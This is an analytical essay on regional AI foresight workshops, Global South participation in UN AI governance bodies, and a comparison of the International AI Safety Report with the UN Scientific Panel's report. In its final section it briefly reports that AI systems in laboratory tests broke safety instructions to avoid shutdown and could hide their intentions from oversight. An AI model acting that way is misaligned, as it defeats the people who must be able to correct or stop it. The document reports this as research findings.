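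Veeger and colleagues conclude that close work with policymakers gave the workshops their influence. This is likely, but the ministries that asked for a workshop were already inclined to use it. Nothing in the five cases suggests that a more representative group had more influence. All five used much the same procedure and recruited the same sorts of people, but they differed in how interested the ministry was.

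A ministry can have its own reasons for that interest. The Costa Rican team wanted ambitious emission cuts that its economic forecasts did not support, and the workshop helped it show that transport, energy and farming groups were willing to go further. The team left out the model results so that participants wouldn't argue about the quality of other data. Participants did add and change measures, but the government had already decided what it hoped to hear and what it didn't want to discuss.

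The programme's own totals need care, because its staff and partners did most of the counting. They counted 18 policies in ten countries worldwide, half of them in force. CCAFS's *National climate, agriculture and socio-economic development policies and plans formulated* gives a shorter list of policies that the scenarios were "informing". That list includes Colombia's action plan, one of the two failures in the Latin American study. The claim may have been fair when CCAFS made it, since the recommendations did exist. Checking the final text later solves some of this recurring problem of attributing uptake.

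Some of the people who worked on the programme have since joined in criticism of this kind of foresight. Vervoort and Veeger co-wrote *Is anticipatory governance opening up or closing down future possibilities?* (Muiderman, Vervoort and colleagues, 2023), which examines climate foresight in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. In the earlier *Approaches to anticipatory governance in West Africa*, Muiderman (2022) found that many participatory processes mostly passed experts' knowledge on to stakeholders or discussed options for adaptation, and seldom opened a debate about whose future to plan for. A crash test fits this description fairly well, because it checks whether a measure will survive and takes the policy's goal as given.

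### Open AIR looks back after a decade

Few people revisit old scenarios to see how they turned out. One exception is Open AIR, a research network on innovation and intellectual property that links the University of Ottawa with universities and institutes in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt. *Foresight Research on African Innovation* (de Beer, Elahi and Ndelle, 2025) describes how the network built scenarios for Africa in 2035 and revisited them in 2024, at the halfway point.

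Open AIR built its original scenarios between 2010 and 2013, with the help of ten workshops. It had no client, whereas most scenarios have one and tend to reflect the client's assumptions and hopes. It tried to include eight groups, from entrepreneurs and judges to representatives of Indigenous communities. The builders spent almost a year studying what might drive change. At a workshop in Nairobi in 2012, they drew between 20 and 30 two-by-two grids, reduced them to five possible futures and kept three. In Wireless Engagement, young companies join the global service economy. In Informal the New Normal, ideas spread through social networks that run on personal trust. In Sincerely Africa, communities rebuild on traditional knowledge.

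The method came from the oil company Shell, and the project's foresight director, Shirin Elahi, had worked on Shell's scenarios. But the content does not look like Shell's. The three futures differ in where innovation comes from, and a patent office could easily overlook two of the sources, informal trade and Indigenous knowledge. So Sardar's complaint that imported methods bring imported images applies only partly here.

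In September 2024 the network invited 20 people to a three-day workshop in Wakefield, Québec. Some had worked on the original scenarios, and others came from the network, people close to it and its funders. Many were members of the African diaspora in North America. They found that nobody had systematically tracked how people used the scenarios. Participants recalled that researchers had used them to find neglected topics, and that policymakers and international bodies, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization, had come across them. They also reported effects on policy and regulation, but de Beer and colleagues do not name a law or rule that changed.

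The clearest effect De Beer and colleagues document is on the Open AIR network itself. In October 2024 Open AIR included the scenarios in an application for a seven-year research project on intellectual property and climate change, which won funding in mid-2025. De Beer and colleagues partly credit the workshop for this success. But the network had already reached the last stage of the competition when the workshop met, so everyone there had a reason to find the old scenarios still useful. A stricter test would have checked whether each of the 2013 driving forces had developed as the scenario builders expected.

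A search for similar reviews elsewhere found no tradition of them. Grants run out before anyone can judge the results, companies keep their evaluations private, and people who study the future tend to move on to the next project. Without such reviews, foresight programmes rely on anecdotes to show their effects. De Beer and colleagues suggest that Kenyan scenarios from 2000, one of which included violent unrest, may have helped the authorities restore calm after the 2007 election. That is possible, but showing it would require records of what officials read and decided in early 2008.

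### Four young researchers and the future of AI in Africa

The School of International Futures (SOIF), a foresight organisation based in Britain, ran a regional foresight project on AI within AI4D Africa, a programme that supports AI research and policy in sub-Saharan Africa with Canadian and Swedish government money. *The future of AI in Africa* (Karuri-Sebina, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) presents the results. Geci Karuri-Sebina led the project, and four young African researchers, Iman Bashir, Fisayo Oyewale, Shem Omasire and Gideon Olanrewaju, shaped it. The four came from different parts of the continent and from a network of young foresight practitioners who had written stories about Africa's digital future in 2021.

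The researchers first reviewed those stories and other literature for trends. Fifteen organisations from the programme then joined online workshops in the second half of 2022 and a meeting in Dakar, Senegal. From the trends and a workshop the project developed four scenarios that look about 25 years ahead:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Another Green World? | Rural communities run technology hubs as cooperatives and lead innovation |
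| Centre of the Pendulum | Africans argue over whether identity is communal or individual, and technology companies exploit the quarrel |
| Playing the Power Tune | People make public decisions about data and AI through a kind of game |
| From Africa, With Africa and for Africa | Home-grown AI draws on traditional beliefs and sells to the world |

Regional participation changed the content of these four scenarios. They differ in who controls the technology and in what being African means, rather than in how fast AI improves, as the OECD's 2026 scenarios do. GO-Science's uncertainties covered ownership and access, but neither GO-Science nor the OECD asked about identity.

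The project treated the AI of its time as "narrow", with each system built for one task, and expected more general systems later. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, around the end of the workshops, and that description was out of date by the time the summary was published in 2024. The scenarios also omit anything like the dangerous capabilities or the AI race that the 272 experts in the Delphi study rated highest. Karuri-Sebina and colleagues describe the work as normative, meaning that it sets out a future to aim for, so it did not try to identify every risk.

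The recommendations also largely lack the imagination of the stories. They are to invest in infrastructure and clean energy, train people, make AI accountable, keep control of African data, get technologists and officials to work together, and design new institutions. None mentions rural communities or African identity, the subjects of the most original scenarios. Consensus conferences lost unusual ideas in much the same way, when a group had to agree on a list.

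The four researchers could start from questions that a panel in Paris or London would probably not have asked. Karuri-Sebina and colleagues write that the four's part in the work "ensures" that its results match the needs of the next generation, but four people can't ensure that for a continent with hundreds of millions of young people, most of whom have never heard of foresight.

In August 2023, specialists in climate, data and AI held a similar workshop in New Delhi to imagine how AI might affect climate policy and farming. Digital Futures Lab's *Future Scenarios* records their worries about companies selling climate and farm data, dependence on private firms and the loss of traditional knowledge. Control of data and respect for local knowledge came up in two separate regional exercises, but they rank low or do not appear among the leading risks identified by the mostly Northern expert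 panel, although its members did worry about the centralisation of power.

### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU) adopted its Continental AI Strategy at about the time SOIF's summary appeared. Communications ministers approved it in June 2024, and the AU's Executive Council endorsed it in July. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and has five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, building the capacity to develop and use it, limiting its risks, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and beyond. Its priority sectors include agriculture, health and education.

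Much of this matches AI4D's recommendations, which also call for better infrastructure, more skills, control over data, rules to protect people and more cooperation. The AU gives more weight to private investment and start-ups, and to the safety and security of AI systems, which Karuri-Sebina and colleagues mostly treat as a matter of privacy and cybersecurity. The AU's five areas contain nothing as distinctive as rural cooperatives or public decisions made through a game.

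These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because almost any development plan for AI would include skills and infrastructure. The ministers cannot have used the published summary, because Karuri-Sebina and colleagues last checked one of its web sources on 21 June 2024, about a week after the ministers had approved the strategy. Ideas from the 2022 workshops could have reached the AU earlier through the organisations that attended, but nobody has documented this. SOIF's *Envisioning AI futures in Africa* lists the scenarios, a vision, roadmaps and new skills among the results, but no policy.

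### Numbers or control

Organisers of small regional panels have a good answer to the complaint that too few people take part. They can say it matters most that people from the region choose the uncertainties, because even a few people who do so affect every scenario in the set. Commenting on finished scenarios can change only the details, even when hundreds of people take part.

For ISS African Futures' *State Futures in the Global South*, the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa held online workshops for experts from sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, Latin America and Asia, with between 7 and 19 people in each. Another 40 had attended an earlier workshop on the method. But the project used four global scenarios that the institute had already written to explore Africa's development. A Latin American expert could describe how the Divided World scenario would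 affect governments in her region, but she could not replace it with a different future. More experts took part than wrote SOIF's scenarios, but they had less control. The organisers were from the Global South themselves, and they still set the frame for other parts of it.

The argument about control is right but incomplete, because it does not specify who in the region chooses the uncertainties. Officials and researchers in East Africa chose integration and the style of government, whereas small farmers might have chosen the price of seed or the security of their land. Control over the uncertainties moves power from one set of experts to another unless the group includes people who live with the consequences.

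### Who pays

Foreign money supported all the work on AI and innovation described here. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) helped pay for Open AIR and AI4D. Sweden's development agency also supported AI4D. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, commissioned the workshop in New Delhi. Muiderman (2022) concludes in *The anticipatory governance of sustainable futures* that technical foresight built on Western science and funding may push out other views of the future.

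The funders seem to influence the subject and the vocabulary more than the conclusions. AI4D set out to promote inclusive and responsible AI, and at the end of SOIF's process the 15 organisations agreed on a vision of "a transformed Africa that is healthy and peaceful through inclusive and responsible AI". They may well believe in it, but the words "inclusive and responsible" came from the programme. A group that thought Africa should spend its money on roads and leave AI alone for ten years would not have been included.

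The small number of funders also keeps the circle of practitioners small. In August 2024 de Beer presented Open AIR's scenarios at an IDRC seminar in Ottawa. The other case study came from Tanja Hichert, who helped develop the southern African scenarios. Such meetings help people learn from each other and make it likely that the next programme will start from similar ideas.

An African government or the AU could fund foresight itself, though as the client it would have views of its own. Longer grants would be easier to arrange. Open AIR's new funding lasts seven years from 2025, which is longer than usual, but it will end about three years before 2035, when the three scenarios could first be compared with what happened in Africa.

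## How Global South governments and experts entered AI governance

Regional programmes let Africans and Latin Americans write their own scenarios, but their governments took no part in the meetings that produced most early international agreements on AI. Those governments have since gained a bigger role, mainly through the UN, where every state has one vote. They have won seats on UN bodies and wording in UN texts, but so far little money and no control over the companies that build AI.

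### The 118 countries

The usual evidence of exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of a sample of seven prominent AI initiatives. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and in Seoul (2024).

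| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

Being party to an initiative mostly meant endorsing its text, so the number of initiatives a country joined doesn't measure its influence. A country could sign the Bletchley declaration without having written any of it. Only the seven G7 members were party to all seven initiatives, because the sample included a G7 ministers' statement that no other country could join.

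The figure of 118 would stay the same without the G7 statement, but it depends on the body's decision to leave out regional agreements and three UN texts: UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Nearly every state took part in the UN texts, so including any one of them would have cut the figure to almost zero. The count therefore measures exclusion from groups that choose their own members.

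Only nine of the 118 countries are among the top 60 AI nations, according to a presentation by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. AI rules still matter to the others because they use systems that people elsewhere designed, often for different conditions. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Tanzania, whose government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair. Existing algorithms, trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, did badly, so the government and a team of scientists had to label their own data.

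### From the Advisory Body to the Global Digital Compact

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the Advisory Body in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served as individuals, not as representatives of governments or employers.

They recommended seven things: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange on technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The fund would pay for things poorer countries lack, such as computing power to train and adapt models.

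The body published its final report on 19 September 2024. Three days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, by consensus. They committed to a scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, which means developing the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to use and govern AI.

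The Compact's request for financing clearly drew on the body's work, because it names the body's proposal for a fund. The body's influence on the panel and the dialogue is less clear. Negotiators can hardly have taken them from a report three days old, though the body had published an interim report the previous December and held dozens of consultations. The Compact's commitments were also narrower than the body's proposals. The fund became a set of options to study, and the commitment to a dialogue does not mention sharing information about serious AI incidents, although the body had wanted governments to use the dialogue for this.

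### What the Group of 77 asked for and got

The Compact left the details to negotiations in New York, which Costa Rica and Spain led from January to August 2025. The Group of 77 and China (G77) has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the UN. That year, Iraq spoke for the group and Kenyan diplomats negotiated for it. The G77 set out its model for the panel in a speech on 19 February, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), a title it gives all its UN speeches.

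The Group wanted the panel to work like the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, in which governments form a plenary, elect the leadership and approve the summaries that scientists write. The G77 added further requests on 14 March. The General Assembly adopted the result on 26 August as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| What the Group asked for | What the Assembly adopted |
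|---|---|
| Governments form the panel's plenary and elect its bureau | 40 experts serve as individuals and elect their own chairs |
| Fair representation of the South at every level | Balanced geographic representation, one co-chair from a developing country, no more than two members of one nationality |
| Power to commission studies on gaps in knowledge | Assessments of existing research only |
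| Fellowships or training programmes | No programme; encouragement to UN agencies to use the panel's work in their own training |
| A separate track of the Dialogue for governments | One meeting for everybody, with a segment for senior officials |
| A Dialogue in a fixed place, not merged with other meetings | Up to two days a year alongside other UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York |
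| Policy recommendations or shared frameworks | A summary by the co-chairs, and "common understandings" in 2027 |
| No high-level review of the panel or the Dialogue | A possible decision on their future at the 2027 review of the Compact |

The Group lost most of the arguments about structure but did better on subject matter. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a June 2025 version, described one of the Dialogue's themes only as "capacity gaps". The August version of that theme covers access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. Negotiators also added open-source AI as a theme, a limit of two members per nationality and an instruction to consider candidates from developing countries.

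A smaller but more distinctive addition concerns funding. In March the Group asked for the funding arrangements to be open to all states "in full transparency". The June draft had nothing on this, but the August text requires donors' contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency".

The G77 probably deserves credit for much of the new wording. It had made these requests before June, and on the day of adoption it described capacity-building as the first of its core priorities. However, drafts don't show who proposed a phrase, and other governments may have wanted the same things.

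The Group had less success in securing a firm outcome. CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy, reports in its news item *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that in July negotiators removed an earlier draft's provision for consultations on an AI governance resolution. This left the promise of "common understandings", which is weaker because states can agree on an understanding without committing to anything.

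Tony Oweke, who had represented the bloc in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a limited link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke was on one side of the dispute, but the Group's own speeches support his account.

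The Group had a good reason for its position, since a country with hardly any AI researchers is unlikely to have one among 40 experts but would have a vote in a plenary. However, a plenary would have slowed the work. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries, and an AI report that took half as long would describe systems no longer in use. Governments could also have blocked findings about their own use of AI for surveillance. The independent panel was probably the better choice, provided that its members came from a wide enough range of countries.

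### Forty experts from 2,600 candidates

The resolution required an open call with published criteria. More than 2,600 people were candidates, and Guterres recommended 40 of them for a term from February 2026 to February 2029. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the search covered 140 countries and that the members come from all five UN regions.

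The limit of two members per nationality guarantees at least 20 nationalities and means that Americans and Canadians can hold at most four of the 40 seats, or 10 per cent. By comparison, 43 per cent of the experts who rated 24 AI risks in 2025 and gave their region were in North America.

Nationality is an imperfect guide to where someone's views come from, though. A Nigerian professor at Stanford counts as Nigerian, and she brings her own knowledge of Nigeria but not necessarily that of people who never left. It helps that no more than two members may share an employer and that candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. Even so, the employer rule doesn't limit how many members come from one industry, and Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

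The panel's first co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The UN process therefore brought in many new people but still overlapped with the circle already advising governments.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The United States had asked for a recorded vote and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated.

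Another 72 states did not vote, so the majority was overwhelming among those voting but only about 61 per cent of the membership. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group of 77, which had welcomed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The American objection carries more weight than one vote, because most of the leading AI developers are American. The United States had sponsored the Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, under the previous administration.

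### India hosts a summit

India gained influence over the agenda by hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth main meeting in its series and the first in a developing country. The earlier ones were held in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

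The emphasis has changed since the first meeting. Britain called that event an AI Safety Summit and concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. India built its programme around "people, planet and progress". Safe and trusted AI was one of seven working groups, along with groups on skills, inclusion and wider access to resources such as computing power and data.

Hosting the summit gave control of the agenda to India, one Southern government with its own AI industry, rather than to the South as a whole. Countries outside the Bletchley and Seoul declarations could now attend a meeting closer to their concerns, but they had not set its agenda. A host has this influence only once, and the next summit is in Geneva. Because the summits produce voluntary declarations, India's gain was limited to a year's influence over what ministers discussed.

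### The first Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, counts more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. The higher count may include people who only registered. By either count, most of the 118 countries must have attended.

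In the six months before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The rankings don't separate participants by region, so they can't show whether Southern companies or campaigners shared their governments' priorities.

Speaking for the Group of 77 in Geneva, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The G77 argued that the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology", not just access to the technology itself. It asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination within the UN.

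The South Centre, a research organisation that belongs to developing countries, made a similar case in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that these countries could come to depend on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data.

The co-chairs adopted much of this. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary by the UN's digital office (ODET), lists four areas of emerging agreement. The first includes building "capacity, not access alone". The second covers gaps in computing power, data and skills, the third covers human rights and the protection of children, and the fourth covers international cooperation.

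Compared with Bletchley, official attention had clearly moved towards access and computing power. Southern governments had hardly changed their minds, since the G77 had opened the negotiations in January 2025 by talking about the digital divide, but the venue now included them. The Scientific Panel helped the G77's case by reporting that AI computing is highly concentrated, a finding the group quoted.

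The G77 got only some of its priorities onto the agenda. In April 2026 it complained that the proposed themes left out financing, the proposed Global Fund and the environmental effects of AI, and asked for more attention to jobs. In May it pointed out that the four themes still left out the environment. Neither the environment nor the fund appears by name in the four areas of agreement. The panel plans a brief on the environment, so the subject may return in 2027.

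Getting to the meeting was another problem. The resolution encourages but does not require donors to pay for travel from developing countries, and in April the Group asked what had come of this. It also asked about interpretation and wanted no overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are too small to cover several at once. After the Dialogue, civil society networks issued a joint report asking for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of speaking slots, according to the summary in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

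### Human rights

The Group of 77's speech in Geneva did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements of Türkiye, Japan and the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China launched with Zambia in December 2024, did not mention them either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

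The division doesn't run between North and South, since Japan is on one side and Uruguay on the other. Uruguay was in effect on both sides, because it read out the G77's speech and also made its own. All 134 G77 governments have to accept the group's wording, but a member that cares about human rights can mention them in its national statement. The G77 did include human rights at times. On 13 May, in a session with the subject on the agenda, it had said that AI should respect them.

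The omission in July suggests that human rights were not a priority for the Group's most visible speech, but it doesn't mean that the bloc rejects them. People who learn the South's views only from that speech would miss a position that several Southern governments and many Southern organisations hold.

In March 2026, Lara Castro asked the organisers to keep to paragraph 55 of the Compact, which she cited as basing AI cooperation on human rights law (*Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). She spoke for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American organisation with 20 years of experience in the field.

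### Who speaks for the South

Two networks of Southern organisations published a joint statement three days before the Dialogue. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, the first network has 45 members and the second has 26, from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Their demands in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) overlap with those of the Group of 77 but differ on several important points:

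| | Group of 77 and China, May and July 2026 | Southern civil society, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds too much power | A few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North" | A few American and Chinese corporations |
| Who should pay | Voluntary donors | Richer countries, under common but differentiated responsibilities |
| Computing power | Investment, technology transfer and fair access | A shared public facility, a "CERN for AI" |
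| Dangerous uses | Safeguards, human oversight and transparency | A worldwide moratorium on spyware, social scoring and other high-risk systems |
| Who decides | Governments, with respect for national sovereignty | More participation by the public |

Common but differentiated responsibilities is a principle from climate agreements under which all countries share responsibility for a problem, but those that did most to cause it must do more to address it.

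The networks listed Chinese companies alongside American ones as culprits, which a bloc that speaks as "the Group of 77 and China" will not do. The Group's phrase is accurate but incomplete. The Scientific Panel estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest 500 AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, but a small African country that wants to avoid dependence has reason to worry about both.

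The moratorium divides them for another reason. Governments buy spyware and facial recognition, so a ban would restrict some of the Group's own members. The G77 had expressed concern about surveillance on 8 May, but it proposed safeguards rather than a ban.

Neither the governments nor the experts can claim to resemble the population of the South. Governments have the best formal claim to represent it, though some never won a free election, and their diplomats are not typical citizens. The networks consist of organisations that chose to join and whose staff work on digital policy. The Scientific Panel's members speak only for themselves. None of these groups includes many people like the workshop participants in Ocean View.

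Governments can commit money and pass laws, campaigners can say things that governments have reasons to avoid, and experts can check whether either has its facts right. An official who wants to know what the South thinks should compare all three, especially where they disagree, as they do on surveillance. Anthony and colleagues add that the same harms affect marginalised communities in Europe and North America, whom no Southern bloc represents.

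### An agenda without much power

The case against universal forums is that they can't make developers do anything. The Dialogue cannot make rules, and the resolution excludes military AI. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise their evidence. EJIL: Talk! found that the governments' statements included little about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

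The developers talk to other governments. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership of 24 signatories on the supply of chips and raw materials. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. But Tanner and colleagues' discussion group noted that few of the participants were African.

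Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, explains why states with little to offer in exchange still prefer the UN. The members of smaller arrangements choose who can join and on what terms. A country may get the computing power it needs by joining one, but may have to give up some of the independence it wanted that computing power for.

Defenders reply that a forum can influence what governments discuss even if it has no authority over them. Some members of the discussion group saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for Southern governments to shape global AI governance. The evidence for an effect on the agenda is fairly good at the UN, where the same concerns appear in the Group's speeches, the resolution and the co-chairs' summary. Outside the UN, the evidence is thin. The G7 invited India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt to its summit, and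 China promotes its organisation as a way for countries to build their own capability, but both already had other reasons to seek closer ties with these countries.

Funding would be better evidence, but there has been little so far. Schoemaker describes a capacity-building network with centres nominated in more than 20 countries, and a $3 billion Global Fund for AI that is still only a proposal. At the 2024 summit where governments adopted the Compact, Google's chief executive announced $120 million for AI education and training, while governments asked for a report on financing options.

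So the critics are right about power over developers, and the defenders are right about the UN's agenda. Influence over that agenda could lead to power over developers through national governments, which can regulate the AI sold in their markets and set conditions when they buy it. If many governments adopted similar requirements, companies would have a reason to meet them. The Group already wants a bigger part in writing technical standards, but it also insists that no single model suits every country, which makes common requirements harder to agree on.

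### The 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must lead negotiations on the "common understandings" that resolution 79/325 provided for. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that states still differ on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. Whatever the states agree will feed into the review of the Compact, which the centre says is due in September 2027.

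The co-chairs of that review will also have to decide how much it covers. Schoemaker thinks a narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's paragraphs. A wide one could examine all international arrangements on AI, including those that most countries can't join, and he argues that the review is the only place where everyone affected could examine them. He also suggests mutual evaluation, in which governments assess each other's policies. This practice has changed governments' behaviour in other fields without binding authority.

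The review may also decide whether the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel's members have terms until 2029, but the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more meeting. The Group of 77 argued in 2025 against any high-level review, but it now needs this one to keep the Dialogue going. It could win a vote in the General Assembly without Northern support if all its members turned up and agreed. It can't count on that, because the panel's members received only 117 votes, including Northern ones. A vote also wouldn't get American ministers to attend or raise money for the fund.

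## Which risks two global AI assessments put first

Governments will have more reason to keep the Scientific Panel after the 2027 review if it offers something other assessments don't. Its closest counterpart is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's first report. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, but most of the other authors are different people from different parts of the world. Comparing the two reports is therefore the closest available test of whether a wider membership changes which AI risks an official assessment puts first, though it is a rough test because much else differed too.

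### Two mandates

The Safety Report began with the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments asked for shared evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The new edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrows the subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The General Assembly gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) a broader task, and the panel's first assessment is called the Preliminary Report. Neither assessment is supposed to recommend policies to governments.

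| | Safety Report, February 2026 | Preliminary Report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Authors | 34 writers, nearly all at North American or European institutions | 40 members from all five UN regional groups |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
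| Time taken | About a year | Three months |
| Main text | About 130 pages | About 35 pages |

None of the Safety Report's 34 writers gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India, and one works for Beijing-based Concordia AI. People from the Global South came in later, through an advisory panel that commented on the draft. The report names 29 countries that nominated experts to the panel, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda but not the United States. The writers used the comments "where appropriate", so a Kenyan nominee could object to a paragraph but probably had little chance of adding a chapter.

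Members from the Global South serve as authors on the Scientific Panel. Fifteen of the panel's 40 members come from the UN's group for Western Europe and other mostly Western countries, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Twenty come from the Global South if the two Chinese members are counted, and 18 if they aren't. Africans hold a fifth of the seats but made up about 1% of the experts who rated 24 AI risks in 2025.

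The two groups overlap, so agreement between their reports is not independent confirmation. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany advised the Safety Report and sit on the Panel. The Panel also cites the Safety Report as a source, including on the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm proof of a risk may act too late.

### Eight subjects side by side

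Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from widespread use and affect jobs and human autonomy.

The Panel set out eight main findings and then covered seven fields, from AI science to governance, without classifying risks in this way. The table gives the section numbers in both reports.

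| Subject | Safety Report | Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A risk with its own section (2.2.2): current systems can't cause it, but relevant abilities are improving | Part of a main finding on AI agents (2.6): the risk is growing and oversight is inadequate |
| Misuse | One of the three categories (2.1) | No section of its own; spread over 2.6 to 2.8, 3.4 and 3.5 |
| Labour | A risk with its own section (2.3.1): no effect on total employment so far, but signs of less demand for young workers | A field (3.3): the main open question is who gains |
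| Concentration of computing power | Background to forecasts of AI progress (1.3) | Main finding (2.2): a few firms in a few countries hold most of it |
| Language coverage | A limit on what AI can do (1.2) | Part of a main finding (2.3), and again in 3.6 |
| Capacity to influence AI development | No section | Main finding (2.4) |
| Environment | Left out of this edition | Part of a field (3.4), with a separate brief planned |
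| Children | Examples under crime (2.1.1) and autonomy (2.3.2) | Part of a main finding (2.8), with a separate brief planned |

Both reports cover loss of control, misuse, labour and harm to children. Only the Panel's main findings include concentrated computing power, language and the capacity to influence AI development. The Panel also covered the environment, but not as a main finding.

The two reports differ more in how much space they give each subject than in which subjects they list. The Safety Report has about 51 pages on particular risks, and about half of them deal with malicious use. The longest of these sections, at eight pages, is on loss of control. The Panel's main findings fill 13 pages, and five of those are about who builds AI, where, in which languages and with what effect on everybody else. The Panel gives loss of control one paragraph in its two pages on AI agents (systems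 that plan and act with little supervision) and mentions it more briefly in several other places.

In that paragraph, the Panel sounds, if anything, more worried than Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in the Safety Report that current systems "lack the capabilities" to escape control. The Panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight does not reliably detect a system that hides its intentions. It also reported that, in laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

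Attention to biological weapons fell more between the Safety Report and the Panel's assessment than attention to loss of control did. The Safety Report has seven pages on biological and chemical risks. The Panel mentions them mainly as a gap in the evidence. It writes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. Part of the subject was also outside the Panel's mandate because it is military.

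### The same facts in a different place

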